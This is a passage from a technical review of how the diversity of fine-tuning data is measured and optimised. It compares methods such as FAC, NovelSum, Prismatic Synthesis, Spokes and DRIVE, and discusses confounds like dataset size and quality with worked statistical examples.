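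With only eight datasets, a correlation must be above about 0.71 or below about −0.71 to differ significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level. None of the generic measures in the table reaches that, so even their signs are uncertain. FAC clearly did better than this group, but there are too few datasets to rank the generic measures against each other.

The lexical results do agree with earlier ones from the study that varied response tokens and the maths experiments by Jung and colleagues. Lexical entropy over a whole dataset correlates positively with performance in all three, while shares of distinct words tend to correlate negatively.

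The comparison includes no gradient score and none of the stronger formulas for hidden states, such as NovelSum, so it can't show whether learned features predict performance better than the other model-internal representations.

### Knowledge of the target task

FAC has an advantage unrelated to learned features, because its calculation uses a description of the target task and a reference set of relevant texts, while the generic measures use only the training data. A varied collection of recipes and travel advice could have a high average embedding distance but be useless for training a model to detect toxic queries. It would score low on FAC because few of the features it activates are on the list of relevant ones.

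The information is even more specific for instruction following, where the rubric for judging relevance names AlpacaEval 2.0, the test benchmark, and lists the direct answers it favours as a sign of relevance. This makes the gap between 0.93 and the generic measures weak evidence for measuring diversity inside a model, although using such information is reasonable when you know what the model will be used for.

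A fairer comparison would give the other representations the same information. For instance, researchers could embed the reference texts, keep those relevant to the task, and use facility location to measure how well each training set covers them. Skill-set entropy beat embeddings in the G-Vendi study, which suggests that task knowledge can help without hidden states or gradients.

Li, Wu and colleagues offer a proof that dense embeddings are worse than sparse autoencoders for measuring coverage. Most numbers in a dense embedding are non-zero, while a sparse autoencoder's output has only a few active entries. The proof assigns each relevant feature to the embedding cluster where texts with that feature most often fall, and counts the feature as covered if the training set has any text in that cluster. This can be wrong because a text may fall in the cluster without activating the feature.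 The sparse autoencoder makes no such errors because the proof defines true coverage as activation of the autoencoder's own features.

That makes the result true by definition. Someone could equally define true coverage by embedding clusters and prove that sparse features only approximate it. The proof also doesn't involve how well any trained model performs. At most, it shows that clusters can merge features that the autoencoder separates.

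Li, Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is more informative. They replaced the features with clusters of LLaMA's hidden states, generated examples for clusters with too little data, and kept the number of examples the same.

| How the researchers chose what to generate | Toxicity detection score |
|---|---|
| No generated data | 38.97 |
| Underrepresented clusters of hidden states | 45.57 |
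| Random learned features | 50.61 |
| Missing, task-relevant learned features | 62.60 |

Learned features beat clusters by 17.0 points when the researchers selected the features for relevance, but by only 5.0 when they chose them at random. About 12 of the 17 points therefore come from knowing which features are relevant and missing. The experiment doesn't show how much comes from knowing that a feature is relevant and how much from knowing that it is missing.

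The remaining 5 points are some evidence for sparse features, which may be easier to turn into good prompts because each has a short description. However, both representations come from inside LLaMA, so this experiment can't show whether internal representations are better than external embeddings. It also compares ways of generating data and doesn't test how well either kind of coverage predicts performance.

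The relevance labels don't have to be perfect. When the researchers introduced errors into 20 per cent of the labels or descriptions, performance on toxicity detection fell by at most about four points.

### Two hundred examples, different coverage

In the most useful test of coverage itself, Li, Wu and colleagues generated data for 30, 60, 90 or 100 per cent of the missing toxicity features. One series had one example per feature, so the dataset grew with coverage, while the other always had 200 examples. These runs trained only the student's final classification layer, so their scores are lower than those above.

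Performance rose with coverage in both series. With one example per feature, the score rose from 45.6 at 30 per cent coverage to 49.1 at full coverage. Li, Wu and colleagues report on their project page that increasing the 30 per cent dataset from roughly 60 examples to 200 without adding features gained only 0.5 points. The two series coincide at full coverage, where one example per feature comes to about 200 examples. With the total fixed at 200, going from 30 per cent of the features to all of them therefore raised the score by about 3 points.

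Consistent with this result, increasing the number of examples per feature from one to two in a separate run, with all features covered, raised the score only from 49.12 to 49.16.

Dataset size therefore can't explain the benefit of coverage in this task. The datasets also come from one generator and one procedure, so they are more alike than those behind the headline correlation. But the test doesn't show that FAC is the right measure of what changed. A 200-example dataset for 30 per cent of the features has about three examples per feature, all written from the same description and the same pair of sample texts. These examples probably resemble one another in wording and meaning, so an embedding score or two-word entropy might also have ranked the datasets correctly.

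The results for the other tasks are harder to interpret. On instruction following, the only instruction-tuning task, the win rate rose from 10.2 to 21.3 per cent as the share of features covered went from 30 to 100 per cent. If each feature again had one example, the dataset also grew from about 600 examples to 2,000, so some of the improvement may come from its size.

### Features from another model

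All the scores so far use features from LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. For toxicity detection, this model is also the student, so FAC is student-specific there. For instruction following, the student is Llama-3-8B, a closely related base model.

Li, Wu and colleagues tested whether features from the student model work best. They trained separate sparse autoencoders for the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, then tried all 27 combinations of feature source, text generator and student on toxicity detection.

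None of the three student models did best with its own features. Qwen scored 1.60 to 5.13 points higher with training data produced using LLaMA's features than with data produced using its own, depending on which model wrote the examples. LLaMA's features also worked best for Mistral, while Mistral's features worked best for LLaMA.

This is fairly strong evidence that the student's own space isn't always the best place to measure diversity. In the NovelSum experiment, the student's hidden states had a small lead, but Yang and colleagues had also used them to select the datasets. Here, the students' own features had no advantage even though the researchers used them to design the data. However, the experiment compares datasets built from different features, so it doesn't show which model's FAC would best predict performance across a fixed group of datasets.

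The number of useful features in an autoencoder may matter more than whether its underlying model matches the student. Qwen activated the fewest explicitly toxic features of the three models, which Li, Wu and colleagues attribute to its stronger safety training. An autoencoder trained on Qwen may therefore have fewer useful features for this task, but its features could be better than LLaMA's for another.

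The researchers conclude that the three model families share a feature space. Part of their evidence is that one dataset, designed and written with LLaMA, improved LLaMA by 10.2 points, Mistral by 19.6 and Qwen by 16.8. But the models were trained on text, not on LLaMA's features, and good training text can help models with very different internal representations. A direct test would check whether the same texts activate matching features in each model.

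They also argue that gradient scores transfer poorly because they depend on one model. The G-Vendi results are evidence against this, since gradients from a small Qwen model predicted the performance of Llama and DeBERTa student models well.

### Weak results on reasoning

FAC has much less support on multi-step problems. Li, Wu and colleagues generated data for missing features and tested three models on school maths problems from GSM8K and programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

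| Student | GSM8K after training (%) | Gain in points | LiveCodeBench after training (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 84.53 | 0.75 | 12.21 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.24 | 1.51 | 8.40 | 1.53 |
| Qwen2-7B | 85.60 | 0.31 | 11.45 | 0.76 |

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so an accuracy near 84 per cent has a standard error of about one point, and the gains for LLaMA and Qwen are smaller than that. The LiveCodeBench percentages are all consistent with a test set of 131 problems. If the set was that size, the three student models solved zero, two and one more problems after training.

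The researchers suggest that reasoning depends on computations spread across several layers, while their autoencoder reads only one. Their pooling may add to the problem, because keeping only each feature's highest activation discards the order in which features appear. Two solutions that apply the same operations in a different order could activate the same features even if only one is correct. Gradients depend on the whole response, and Jung and colleagues found that gradient diversity predicted maths results well. The researchers don't report how FAC correlates with performance on either reasoning benchmark.

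## Building datasets to score high: does the tuned model improve?

Most tests so far checked whether a diversity score correlates with a tuned model's results. A score can do so because it tracks something else that matters, such as response quality. A harder test is to choose data that raises the score, train a model on it, and see whether the model improves. When Bilmes and colleagues did this with images, accuracy rose with the Vendi Score at moderate values but fell at the highest ones.

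A clean test would draw two datasets of the same size from one pool, fine-tune the same model on each, and vary only the diversity score. Nobody can fully meet the last condition, because selecting different examples also changes their topics, lengths and difficulty. The best available control is to put a rival score through the same procedure. To compare representations, researchers would run one selection algorithm on a language model's internal vectors and again on external embeddings, then fine-tune on both selections. NovelSelect, Prismatic Synthesis, FAC Synthesis, Spokes and DRIVE each ran part of this experiment, but none ran all of it.

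### NovelSelect

NovelSelect is an algorithm that Yang and colleagues built to find datasets with a high NovelSum, their sum of density-aware distances that gives near neighbours the most weight. Finding the best possible 10,000 examples out of 396,000 is computationally infeasible, so the algorithm is greedy. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the candidate $x$ with the highest novelty relative to the set $X$ chosen so far:

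$$v(x)=\sum_{x_j\in X}\frac{1}{\pi_x(j)}\,\sigma(x_j)^{0.5}\,d(x,x_j).$$

As before, $\pi_x(j)$ is the rank of $x_j$ among the neighbours of $x$, $\sigma$ is the density factor and $d$ is cosine distance.

For example, suppose the set already has two examples on a line, one at 0 in a crowded region with $\sigma=1$ and one at 10 in a sparse region with $\sigma=1/4$. A candidate at 4 has novelty $4+\tfrac12(6\times\tfrac12)=5.5$, and a candidate at 6 has novelty $4\times\tfrac12+\tfrac12(6)=5$. Both candidates are four units from their nearest chosen neighbour, but the algorithm picks the one at 4 because its neighbour is in the crowded region.

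NovelSelect only approximately maximises NovelSum, because it doesn't account for how adding an example changes the novelty of those already in the set. Computing the vectors for the whole pool took just under two hours, and selecting 10,000 examples then took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

The table gives results for LLaMA-3-8B, averaged over three runs. The last column is the sum of the two z-scores.

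| Selection | MT-bench | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.18 | 75.47 | 1.20 |
| NovelSelect | 6.47 | 78.07 | 1.55 |
| K-means | 6.33 | 75.46 | 1.32 |
| K-center-greedy | 6.33 | 75.30 | 1.31 |
| QDIT (diversity only) | 6.21 | 75.91 | 1.25 |
| Repr Filter | 6.17 | 72.57 | 1.05 |

NovelSelect scored highest on both benchmarks, beating random selection by 0.29 points on MT-bench and 2.6 points on AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 78 per cent has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the published table includes no measure of variation between runs. The improvement is likely real because it appears on both benchmarks, but its size is uncertain.

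This test is fairly well controlled, since the pool, dataset size and student model were the same throughout. Its NovelSum scores also go beyond the range of the correlation study, reaching 0.762 compared with 0.693 for the best K-means sets, without the reversal that Bilmes and colleagues saw.

The NovelSelect datasets had the highest values of any selection on NovelSum and also on six of the other eleven scores, including average cosine distance, the Vendi Score and log determinant distance. Some of these other scores are poor explanations for the improvement because they were barely higher than for K-center-greedy. The Vendi Score was less than 1 per cent higher and cluster inertia about 2 per cent higher, while NovelSum was 11 per cent higher. But nobody ran a greedy search for the highest log determinant on the same vectors, which would be a natural rival to NovelSelect.

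The experiment also used only LLaMA's hidden states, so it is evidence for the NovelSum formula but does not show whether the same algorithm would do as well with an external embedding model.

### Random selection is a strong baseline

Two papers from 2024 had already questioned whether elaborate selection is worthwhile. Tingyu Xia and colleagues (not the team behind *LESS*) subtitled *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* "Random selection is almost all you need". In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito argued that instruction-selection strategies fail to generalise. Yang and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that some selection methods don't carry over to new settings and sometimes do worse than random selection.

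Their own LLaMA results partly agree. Repr Filter, the worst of the four older methods, did worse than random selection, and the best beat random selection by only 0.12 on the combined scale. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the student, however, all four beat random selection, and Repr Filter scored 1.35 to random selection's 0.87. A method can therefore do worse than random selection with one student and better with another, even with the same pool and benchmarks.

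Random selection is hard to beat partly because a large random sample already covers its pool well. The random LLaMA datasets had a partition entropy of 9.80, out of a maximum of 9.97. They also had the same facility location score as the QDIT sets, even though an algorithm had chosen the QDIT sets to maximise that score. Selecting for coverage can therefore improve very little on a random sample from this pool. Random selection should be easier to beat when the pool is very repetitive or the subset is small.

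Later results are also mixed. In the medical experiments in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, selecting for diverse hidden states beat random selection by only 0.3 points. The gain from NovelSelect looks larger, but it comes from one student model and one data pool. Tests of a new selection method should therefore compare it with several random subsets of the same size, ideally using more than one student model.

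### Prismatic Synthesis: generating what the pool lacks

Selection can only use examples that already exist. Prismatic Synthesis, from Jung and colleagues, generates new ones to fill gaps in gradient space. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of every example in the current pool with a small proxy model, and sort the gradients into clusters. The number of clusters is 1 per cent of the number of examples.
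2. Show a language model a few examples from the pool and have it write new ones.
3. Keep only the new examples that fall in sparse clusters, here the smaller half of them.

Suppose a pool of 1,000 examples has ten clusters, and the five smallest contain 200 examples in total. If the new examples follow the same pattern, four out of five fall in the large clusters, and the method discards them. The pool then grows only in the five smallest clusters, which should raise its G-Vendi (the Vendi Score of the gradients), but the method must generate several times more text than it keeps.

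The cleaner of the two maths comparisons tests Prismatic Synthesis against plain generation, which keeps everything the language model writes, and against generation with personas in the prompts. Jung and colleagues took five subsets of the plain and persona-guided data at each size, up to 100,000 examples, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on each subset. They averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks.

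Persona-guided data did best below 5,000 examples but soon levelled off, ending at about the same accuracy as plain data. Both stopped improving somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 examples, while Prismatic Synthesis continued to improve. The published curves don't give exact figures, so its lead is hard to quantify. Its curve also extends to a million examples, where there is no plain or persona-guided data to compare it with.

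This is good evidence that filtering for sparse regions helps more than adding personas. Generating more plain data to match the number of discarded examples probably wouldn't close the gap, because plain data had stopped helping. But the experiment doesn't show that the regions have to be in gradient space. Testing that would require running the same loop with clusters of external embeddings. Sparse clusters may also contain harder problems, in which case some of the benefit comes from difficulty.

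### The headline result for PrismMath-7B

In the better-known result, Jung and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on a million generated problems to make PrismMath-7B. It averaged 75.25 per cent on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 72.80 for DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The solutions in PrismMath-7B's training data came from a 32-billion-parameter model, smaller than the 671-billion-parameter R1 that generated the solutions for DeepSeek's model.

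The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to diversity. They were trained on different problems, with different teachers and probably different numbers of examples. Jung and colleagues also sampled three solutions to each problem and kept those on which a majority agreed, which raises quality whether or not the problems are varied. Their prompt asked for problems "similar or harder" than the examples, so difficulty may have increased too.

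The results on individual benchmarks weaken the case further. The largest difference is on GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned-up set of school problems, where PrismMath-7B got 95.95 per cent and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 89.91. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct already scored 96.11 before any of this training, so PrismMath-7B only kept an ability it started with. That benchmark accounts for about a third of PrismMath-7B's average lead, which falls from 2.45 points to 1.9 over the other six. On the 2024 AIME, a hard school competition, PrismMath-7B was ahead by 2.4 points, but each model's score has a standard error of about 1.9.

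Their natural language inference comparison at least uses the same student model throughout. DeBERTa-v3-large averaged 74.28 per cent on eight benchmarks after training on 515,000 examples from Prismatic Synthesis, compared with 66.18 per cent after training on a mixture of three established datasets with 943,000 examples. Dataset size can't explain the 8-point gain, since the better dataset was smaller, but the generator might, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the new data, while people and ChatGPT produced the older sets. Here too, the prompt called for more challenging problems, and some of the largest gains were on ANLI, a benchmark designed to be difficult for models.

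### FAC Synthesis against Prismatic Synthesis

Li, Wu and colleagues compared Prismatic Synthesis with their own method, FAC Synthesis. Their method raises Feature Activation Coverage, the share of task-relevant learned features that a dataset activates. For each missing feature, a language model first writes a few texts from the feature's description. The researchers then write a second prompt, using the text that activates the feature most strongly as a good example and the one that activates it least as a bad example. They keep the new texts with the strongest activations. On toxicity detection, this second step raised coverage from 69.6 to 81.8 per cent.

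They gave both methods the same number of generated examples and trained the students in the same way:

| Task | Generated examples | FAC Synthesis | Prismatic Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 200 | 62.60 | 52.11 |
| Toxicity detection, training only the final layer | 200 | 49.12 | 45.43 |
| Reward modelling | 300 | 76.22 | 70.73 |
| Steering: sycophancy | 3 | 40.67 | 16.67 |
| Steering: survival instinct | 3 | 40.00 | 16.00 |
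| Instruction following (length-controlled win rate, %) | 2,000 | 20.27 | 7.68 |

FAC Synthesis did best in every row, and its lead on instruction following is far too large to be noise in the judging. The toxicity result is less certain. The two methods' standard deviations are 4.4 and 6.4 points, so if each method were run once, their order would reverse about one time in eleven. The lead also drops from 10.5 points to 3.7 when only the final layer is trainable. The steering rows are based on three generated examples per method.

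The larger problem is that only FAC Synthesis has information about the target task, which it gets from its reference set and relevance labels. Jung and colleagues designed Prismatic Synthesis for cases where the target is unknown, and to expand a large pool over many rounds. 200 examples leave it little room to do that.

This information seems to matter. In the control experiment, which used randomly picked learned features, the toxicity score was 50.61, slightly below the 52.11 for Prismatic Synthesis. Learned features had no visible advantage over gradients until the researchers chose features that were both relevant and missing. A fairer comparison would give Prismatic Synthesis the same reference set and let it generate data for clusters that contain reference texts but few training examples. Jung and colleagues propose a target-aware version of their method as future work.

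The methods may also have used different language models to write their data. Li, Wu and colleagues used the official code for Prismatic Synthesis but don't state that every method used the same generator. In their tests of FAC Synthesis, replacing LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct with GPT-4o mini lowered the final-layer toxicity score by 1.9 to 4.2 points, depending on the sampling temperature. These drops are comparable to FAC Synthesis's 3.7-point lead over Prismatic Synthesis in the same setting.

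They also tried a second round with a student that had scored 61.08 on toxicity detection. They found 113 features it still lacked and generated data that activated about 64 per cent of them. After further training, the score rose to 64.18. The student also got more data and more training, so crediting the gain to the new features would require a control with an equal number of ordinary examples.

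### Spokes: embeddings and gradients as places to search

Spokes, the method Lee and colleagues developed for choosing pretraining text, comes closest to running one algorithm on two representations. Instead of adding documents one at a time, it gives each document $i$ a weight $w_i$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and adjusts them to maximise

$$\alpha\ln\Big(\sum_i w_iq_i\Big)+(1-\alpha)\ln\mathrm{VS}(K_w),\qquad (K_w)_{ij}=\sqrt{w_iw_j}\,\cos(g_i,g_j).$$

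Here $q_i$ is a quality rating, $g_i$ is the document's gradient, and $\mathrm{VS}$ is the Vendi Score, computed from the eigenvalues of $K_w$. With $\alpha=0$, only diversity counts. At the end, the method keeps the documents with the largest weights.

Three documents with gradients (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a Vendi Score of 1.89 when their weights are equal. Changing the weights to ¼, ¼ and ½ gives each direction half the total weight and raises the score to 2. The third document now has the largest weight, so it is chosen first.

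Lee and colleagues ran this optimisation on gradients from Qwen3-0.6B-Base and on vectors from an embedding model of the same size. Random samples had similar Vendi Scores in both spaces. Optimisation raised the gradient score a lot but the embedding score only slightly. They conclude that gradients capture finer differences between documents.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the researchers didn't train a model on the embedding-based selection. A score that is easy to raise isn't necessarily useful, since near-random text had the highest G-Vendi in the GRACE study. The selections from the two spaces also differed in document length. The embedding-based selection averaged 827 tokens per document, compared with 1,230 for a random sample, before the researchers cut all texts to 768 tokens for scoring.

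The models they did train gained only about half a point from diversity alone, as reported earlier. The table also gives results for the other ways of choosing half of each web collection (DCLM and the less heavily filtered FineWeb), again as average accuracy on ten benchmarks.

| How the half was chosen | DCLM | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| Removing near-duplicates by embedding | 52.5 | 44.0 |
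| Highest quality rating | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Gradient diversity only | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Gradient diversity and quality | 54.0 | 46.5 |

On FineWeb, random selection beat both near-duplicate removal and quality filtering, the two standard methods. Selecting for both quality and diversity did best on both collections, even though its average quality rating was lower than that of quality-only selection (2.95 against 3.18). Diversity therefore seems to help in a way that the quality rating doesn't measure.

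The size of that contribution is uncertain. On FineWeb, the combined method beat the quality filter by 1.9 points, but 1.4 of those came from one benchmark, BoolQ. The quality-filtered model scored 49.5 per cent on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, no better than random guessing. Over the other nine benchmarks, the lead was about 0.6 points. These are also pretraining results, so they are only indirect evidence about instruction tuning.

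### DRIVE: switching the diversity term off

The tightest control comes from a method that doesn't select data at all. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DRIVE*, gave every training example a weight that changes during fine-tuning, with the aim of teaching a model a new task without erasing its older abilities. The weights maximise

$$\sum_i w_ic_i+\eta\log\det\Sigma_w-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,p).$$

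The first term gives more weight to useful examples. Early in training, $c_i$ is high for examples that the original model already predicts well, and later it is high for examples that the current model still gets wrong. The middle term measures diversity through the determinant of $\Sigma_w$, the weighted covariance of the student's hidden states. This determinant, much like the determinant score of Wang and colleagues, is large when the hidden states spread out in many directions. The last term keeps the weights close to a reference distribution $p$, which is uniform in the main experiments.

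Increasing the weight of an example with centred hidden state $x$ raises the diversity term at a rate of $x^{\top}\Sigma_w^{-1}x$, known as the example's leverage. Suppose ten equally weighted examples have length 1, with nine pointing east and one pointing north. Ignoring the centring, the covariance is 0.9 along the east axis and 0.1 along the north axis, so the leverage is about 1.1 for each eastern example and 10 for the northern one. The method therefore shifts weight to the northern example. GRACE uses nearly the same quantity but treats high leverage in a teacher's gradients as a bad sign. Both approaches can be right, since an unusual example may deserve more attention within a sound dataset, while many unusual examples may indicate that a teacher's responses don't suit the student.

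Setting $\eta$ to zero removes the diversity term and leaves the data, the student and the other two terms unchanged. Liu and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B and MetaMathQA, a set of maths problems, and measured accuracy on GSM8K and three tests of general ability.

| Version | General ability | GSM8K | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 57.51 | 77.03 | 67.27 |
| No diversity term | 56.18 | 74.78 | 65.48 |
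| Equal total weight for each of seven clusters | 55.20 | 74.80 | 65.00 |

The diversity term added 1.8 points on average and helped with both the new task and the older abilities. The full method's average had a standard deviation of 0.5 points over five runs, so the difference is probably real, although the ablation table doesn't report standard deviations for the other versions. Dataset size and response quality can't explain the gain, because every version trained on the same examples.

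Liu and colleagues present the last row as evidence that their term works better than balancing clusters. Balancing clusters also did slightly worse than using no diversity term. How a method encourages diversity can evidently matter as much as whether it does, even when the hidden states are the same.

Adding leverage also makes the weights more uneven, which could help for reasons unrelated to variety. Shuffling the leverage values among the examples would test this. Liu and colleagues ran such a test on the usefulness scores $c_i$, where shuffling lowered performance by 2.2 points, but their main results don't include one for leverage. They also don't compute the diversity term from external embeddings or gradients, although this would be an easy change to the formula and leave the rest of the experiment intact.

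## Size, quality, length and the choice of datasets as confounds

Datasets that differ in diversity usually differ in other ways too. A confound is a factor, such as response quality, that affects both the diversity score and the result, so the two can rise together even if diversity has no effect. The choice of datasets can also inflate a correlation. This is easiest to check for NovelSum, because Yang and colleagues published enough figures to redo the calculation on part of the data.

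### NovelSum without the duplicated sets

The paper's summary table gives average results for ten ways of building a dataset. Five select different examples from the whole pool, four use a single source each, and one copies sets of 100 examples 100 times. The correlations below are calculated from these averages and don't appear in the paper.

For the five selections from the pool, with LLaMA-3-8B as the student, the arithmetic is:

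| Selection | NovelSum | Difference from mean | Performance | Difference from mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.693 | 0.0132 | 1.32 | 0.094 | 0.00124 |
| K-center-greedy | 0.687 | 0.0072 | 1.31 | 0.084 | 0.00060 |
| Random | 0.675 | −0.0048 | 1.20 | −0.026 | 0.00012 |
| QDIT | 0.673 | −0.0068 | 1.25 | 0.024 | −0.00016 |
| Repr Filter | 0.671 | −0.0088 | 1.05 | −0.176 | 0.00155 |

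The products add up to 0.00336. The squared differences add up to 0.000373 for NovelSum and 0.0481 for performance, so

$$r=\frac{0.00336}{\sqrt{0.000373\times0.0481}}\approx0.79.$$

The same calculation for both students, with plain cosine distance for comparison, gives these Pearson correlations:

| Datasets | LLaMA: NovelSum | LLaMA: cosine distance | Qwen: NovelSum | Qwen: cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
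| All ten | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Five selections from the pool | 0.79 | −0.07 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Two of the errors described earlier affect the first row but not the second. Correcting the performance of the duplicated LLaMA sets to 0.05 lowers the 0.96 to 0.94, and the 0.93 for Qwen relies on single-source results that seem to be on the wrong scale.

Among the five pool selections, NovelSum still predicts tuning results much better than cosine distance on LLaMA. On Qwen its lead disappears, and the two scores rank the five selections in the same order. NovelSum's overall advantage on Qwen therefore comes from separating these selections from the single-source and duplicated datasets.

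Five averages are too few to settle the question, since the 95 per cent interval for the correlation of 0.79 runs from about −0.3 to 0.99. The performance differences are also small. They span 0.27 on the summed scale, and the sampling error of a single AlpacaEval run is about 0.07.

The drop from 0.96 to 0.79 isn't evidence against NovelSum either. A correlation falls when the range of scores narrows, because the same scatter hides more of the trend. The spread of NovelSum among the five selections is only 12 per cent of its spread among all ten. If the scatter around the line were the same everywhere, we would expect a correlation of about 0.4 among the five, so 0.79 is better than expected. The correlation among all ten tests whether a score can be used to detect a bad dataset, while the correlation among the five tests whether it can be used to choose between reasonable ones. The published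 correlation mostly tests the detection of bad datasets, since 24 of the 50 LLaMA runs and 10 of the 25 Qwen runs used duplicated data.

### Repeated runs of one strategy

Most of the LLaMA strategies have three runs, but runs of the same strategy aren't independent evidence about the score. Although two random samples of 10,000 from a pool of 396,000 share only about 250 examples, they have the same mix of topics, almost the same NovelSum and the same expected performance. A thousand more random samples would show precisely where random selection falls on the plot, but not whether another strategy would fall on the line.

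If runs of one strategy correlate with each other at 0.9, three of them carry as much information as $3/(1+2\times0.9)\approx1.07$ independent runs, by the standard formula for effective sample size. The 15 strategies with three runs each then count as about 16 independent runs, and the five single sources bring the total to about 21, close to the number of distinct strategies.

The number of independent runs affects how clearly NovelSum can be separated from partition entropy, the closest competing measure on LLaMA. Their Pearson correlations with performance are 0.98 and 0.93, respectively. With 50 independent runs, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would come close to overlapping but would not overlap. With 20, the intervals overlap, at 0.95 to 0.99 for NovelSum and 0.83 to 0.97 for partition entropy.

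Overlap alone doesn't show that two correlations are equal. Both correlations use results from the same models, so a lucky or unlucky training run affects both, and part of the error cancels when we compare them. A test that accounts for this uses the correlation between the two scores, about 0.94 across the published averages for the 20 strategies. The difference is then about 2.7 standard errors, which is fairly clear evidence that NovelSum did better on these runs. But the test assumes roughly normal data, and the sets made from one repeated example are extreme outliers.

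Yang and colleagues also examined NovelSum's exponents on the same LLaMA runs, and no significance test corrects for this. The Qwen runs are therefore the better check, even though there are fewer of them and their published results contain errors.

The 300 subsets from Jung and colleagues are less repetitive because the team varied the settings of the sampling procedure. But some are mixtures of others, so these too amount to fewer than 300 independent cases.

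### What each study holds constant

The main studies control size much more consistently than quality or length:

| Study | Size | Quality | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (log determinant distance) | large sets cut to 50,000; score divided by size | no control | gradients rescaled to length 1 |
| Yang and colleagues (NovelSum) | 10,000 examples | one pool for most sets | no very short examples; vectors cover at most 256 tokens |
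| Jung and colleagues (G-Vendi) | comparisons within 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 | one generator | gradients rescaled to length 1; tests with set answers |
| *From Macro to Micro* (token variety) | comparisons within 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 | one model wrote all responses | one series near 500 tokens |
| Panigrahi and colleagues (GRACE) | same prompts and number of responses | no control, since teachers differ on purpose | gradients multiplied by the logarithm of length |
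| Li, Wu and colleagues (Feature Activation Coverage) | same number of generated examples | no control across methods | length-controlled win rate for instruction following |

### Size

Larger datasets usually produce better models, and many diversity scores rise with size, so comparing datasets of different sizes can produce a correlation between diversity and performance even if diversity has no effect. How a score responds to size depends on its formula. If NovelSum's density factor is ignored, two examples at distance 1 have a novelty of 1 each, for a total of 2. If one of them is copied, the two copies have a novelty of 0.5 each and the other example has 1.5. The total rises to 2.5 although the copy adds no new content, while the average per example falls from 1 to 0.83.

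The Vendi Score handles exact copies better, because copying a whole dataset leaves the shares along each direction, and therefore the score, unchanged. But the score still rises when a larger sample includes kinds of example that a smaller one missed. Suppose a source produces 1,000 equally common kinds of example, with no similarity between kinds. The expected Vendi Score is then about 560 for a sample of 1,000, about 950 for 10,000, and about 990 for 50,000.

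Whether the score levels off like this depends on the similarity function. According to *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024), the score levels off even with samples below 10,000 when the similarities are computed from vectors with a limited number of dimensions. In the paper's experiments, it did not level off with a Gaussian kernel, which in effect uses vectors with infinitely many dimensions.

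G-Vendi is computed from gradients with 1,024 dimensions, so the score should be close to its final value at 10,000 examples. Yet for the DiverseReason data it rose from 63 to 104 between 10,000 and 50,000 examples. That increase looks larger than sampling alone would produce, and the paper doesn't explain it.

The strength of a correlation can also change with dataset size. In *From Macro to Micro*, the token entropy of responses correlated with performance at 0.58 for datasets of 10,000 examples, 0.62 for 20,000 and 0.76 for 30,000.

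Datasets with the same number of examples can also differ in how often the student trains on each distinct example. Yang and colleagues trained for three epochs (passes through the data), so a student with two copies of 5,000 examples trained on each one six times, and a student with 100 copies of 100 examples trained on each one 300 times. Copying a small dataset is therefore nearly the same as training on it for longer.

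Training for more epochs on fewer examples sometimes works better. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments that used long worked solutions as training data and varied the number of distinct examples while keeping the total number of weight updates fixed. Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-8B both scored higher on two years of the AIME competition and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, when trained on fewer examples for more epochs. A diversity score that penalises repeated examples would have ranked those training sets in the wrong order.

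The result applies to long reasoning, where each example contains thousands of tokens, and may not hold for the shorter conversations in the NovelSum study. But it undermines the assumption that duplicated sets can safely be used to represent bad data, because whether they are bad depends on the task and on how long training would otherwise last.

### Quality

If someone has measured quality, a partial correlation can estimate how much of the link between diversity and performance remains after allowing for it. Let $d$ be diversity, $p$ performance and $q$ quality. Then

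$$r_{dp\cdot q}=\frac{r_{dp}-r_{dq}\,r_{qp}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{dq}^2)(1-r_{qp}^2)}}.$$

With invented numbers, suppose that diversity correlates with performance at 0.7 and with quality at 0.6, and that quality correlates with performance at 0.8. This gives

$$\frac{0.7-0.6\times0.8}{\sqrt{(1-0.36)(1-0.64)}}=\frac{0.22}{0.48}\approx0.46.$$

About a third of the correlation disappears. If diversity and quality correlated at 0.875 instead, nothing would remain.

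A confound can also hide an effect. If diversity correlates with performance at 0.3 and with quality at −0.4, and quality correlates with performance at 0.6, the partial correlation between diversity and performance, controlling for quality, is 0.74. Something like this may happen when a higher sampling temperature makes responses both more varied and more often wrong.

Controlling for quality removes only part of the confounding if quality is measured imperfectly. If a rating has a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, the two correlations that involve quality in the first example shrink to 0.48 and 0.64, and the partial correlation is 0.58, so controlling for the rating removes only about half of the confounding. Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. With nine datasets, as in the test of log determinant distance, a partial correlation of 0.46 has a 95 per cent interval of about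 −0.36 to 0.88.

None of the main studies reports a partial correlation controlling for quality. Instead, they try to hold quality constant when building their datasets. Jung and colleagues warn against using G-Vendi alone to compare datasets from different processes, and they leave open how steps such as checking answers or filtering for quality would interact with diversity. G-Vendi did much worse on GRACE's mixture of teachers, which is the kind of case their warning covers.

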